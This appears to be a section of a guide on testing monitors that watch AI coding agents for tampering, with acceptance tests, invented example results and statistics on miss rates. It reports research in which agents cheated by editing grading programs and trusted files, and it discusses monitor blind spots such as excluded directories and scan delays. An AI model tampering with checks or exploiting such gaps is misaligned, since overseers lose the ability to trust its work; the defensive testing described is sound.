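*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 agent runs selected from more than 31,000 and found cheating in 314 of them. Because the runs were selected, these figures don't show how common cheating is. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%, after the agent had done legitimate work. A scan at the start would have found nothing, which is a good reason to compare files around each step and again at the end.

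They also worked out which protections would have blocked the routes that agents used. Read-only task files removed about a third of the routes that involved control over trusted files. For four of the seven kinds of weakness they studied, running the checks in a separate environment removed the exposure in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. No form of isolation helped when the checking program accepted work after an error, or when its criteria were too weak to recognize a bad solution. A monitor can have the same two faults, so its tests should include a failed check as well as a changed file.

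### A harmless acceptance test

A tester can check the premises before an agent works on anything valuable. The test needs a disposable project with no real code or credentials, but it should use the same harness, sandbox and settings as the real work. The tester records every version number, makes a commit, and stores a second manifest where the agent's account can't reach it. This manifest lists hashes, permissions and symbolic link targets, so the tester can check the monitor's results independently.

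| Test | Harmless change | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Watched file | Add a comment to `Makefile` with the editing tool, then through the shell, then from a script that `npm test` runs | Three alerts with the right path |
| Permissions | Make an inactive hook executable, after replacing its contents with a single comment | An alert |
| Pinned program | Let a copy of `curl` connect to a test address, then add one byte to the end of the copy | The checker refuses the altered copy |
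| Trusted hook | Add a comment to the script behind an approved hook, then start a new session | The harness asks for approval again |
| Known tree | Edit, delete, rename and add files, then restore the snapshot | The project matches the second manifest |
| Protected records | From the agent's account, try to create an empty file beside the baseline | The operating system refuses |
| Missing baseline | Move the baseline elsewhere before a check | The monitor reports an error and holds the session |

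Adding a byte to the end of a copy of a compiled program is a convenient way to test a pin on Linux, because the program normally still works. The altered copy behaves as before, so if its connection is refused, only the new hash can explain it. Putting the original copy back should make the connection work again. For the test to work, the policy must already allow the copy to reach the test address. The copy must also connect once before it is changed, or trust on first use will accept the altered version.

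The known tree should contain an ignored file, a file above the product's size limit, an executable, a symbolic link and a hard link, because snapshots often miss these. The tester should also create a `notes.md` by hand during the session, because some products delete such files during a restore. A restore that deletes `notes.md` fails this part of the test even if it recovers every old file.

A monitor could pass the detection tests by raising an alert for every change, so the tests also need harmless changes that should raise no alert. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) applies this idea to 280 programming tasks. Its grading system had to reject 20 examples of tampering and accept five legitimate variations, such as source edits that the agent hadn't committed. In a workspace, the harmless changes could include an ordinary source edit, a full build, a reformatted file and a save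 by the user while the agent is working.

*sudo L7* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, takes two precautions that are also useful here. Before examining the files, its grading system stops any processes the agent left running. It also doesn't rely on the project's own git configuration when collecting the changes, because an ignore rule or a hook could hide an edit.

The tester should confirm from the logs that each control was on when it should have been. Dhuri planned to compare agents with and without the filter, but an error in the run script left it on for every run in two groups and off for every run in the third. The error was discovered more than two weeks later, and the comparison was no longer possible.

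Four measurements are enough for most purposes. The results here are invented:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Test changes that raised an alert, divided by all test changes | 30 of 30 |
| Delay | Time of the alert minus time of the change | Median 31 seconds, longest 64 |
| False alarms | Harmless changes that raised an alert, divided by all harmless changes | 6 of 200, or 3% |
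| Files not restored | Paths that differ from the second manifest after the restore | 3 of 40 |

The delays are typical of a monitor that scans once a minute. A change waits an average of 30 seconds and up to 60 seconds for the next scan, plus the time the scan takes. The longest delay matters more than the median because it shows how long a hostile build script could have been active before anyone knew. The test results should list the files that a restore missed by name, since a missing `.env` is a more serious problem than three missing cache files.

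A passing result applies only to the tested version and settings, because products change often. Repeating the test after an update takes little time if a script makes the changes and compares the manifests.

### What 30 successes in 30 trials can show

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the monitor misses a fraction m of all changes of the kind tested. If the trials are independent, the chance of detecting all 30 is:

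(1 − m)³⁰

With a miss rate of 10%, this comes to 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042, so about one test in 24 would still produce a perfect score. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty detections in 30 trials therefore still allow a miss rate of about 10%. The University of York teaches a two-sided version of this calculation, which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 and gives a slightly higher limit of 11.6%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons who haven't yet had a complication with a new operation. With no complications in n cases, the upper limit on the complication rate is roughly 3/n, which also gives 10% here.

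| Result | Highest miss rate still plausible (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 detected | 45% |
| 30 of 30 detected | 9.5% |
| 29 of 30 detected | 14.9% |
| 59 of 59 detected | 5% |
| 299 of 299 detected | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the changes the user cares about. Adding the same comment to `Makefile` 30 times mostly repeats one test. A monitor that leaves out `.git` will detect all 30 changes but miss every altered hook. Spreading the trials over six kinds of change is better, but it leaves only five trials for each kind, so the 45% limit applies to each kind separately. A fixed exclusion will usually show up on the first attempt, though.

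A random check of runs without alerts is also easy to misread. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and used an automatic detector to flag cheating, including edits to the programs that verify the work. A manual review of 50 flagged runs found 3 false alarms, and a review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cheating. By the same formula, up to 5.8% of the unflagged runs could still have involved cheating.

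That can be a large share of all cheating if cheating is rare. Suppose 65 of 1,000 runs are flagged, close to the 6.5% that Thaman's results imply before the test environment was made harder to exploit. If 6% of the flags are false alarms, about 61 are real cases. Another 54 could be hidden among the 935 unflagged runs, so the detector could be missing 47% of cases even if a review found no misses. Narrowing the estimate requires a much larger sample of unflagged runs or a known number of planted cases.

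These formulas all assume that future changes will resemble the tested ones, so they don't cover an adversary who adapts by looking for the kind of change that the test left out. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 existing programming tasks to SplitBench, a grading system that runs an agent's code in one environment and keeps the expected answers and the final decision in another. They required each converted task to reject a set of prepared attacks. The converted tasks rejected all 429 attacks, while the original graders had accepted 230 of them. The 3/n rule would put the highest plausible success rate for attacks like these at 0.7%.

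The researchers then let agents study the grading code, but not the expected answers, and devise their own attacks. About 25% of the completed attempts passed. Most took advantage of weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in the separation.

A user can try something similar on the disposable project. A colleague who knows the monitor's exclusions, its scan times and the reviewer's habits tries to get a harmless marker, such as an agreed comment, into the accepted version without anyone noticing. If the attempt succeeds, the user has a specific gap to close. If it fails, the user knows only that this colleague didn't find a way through in the time available.
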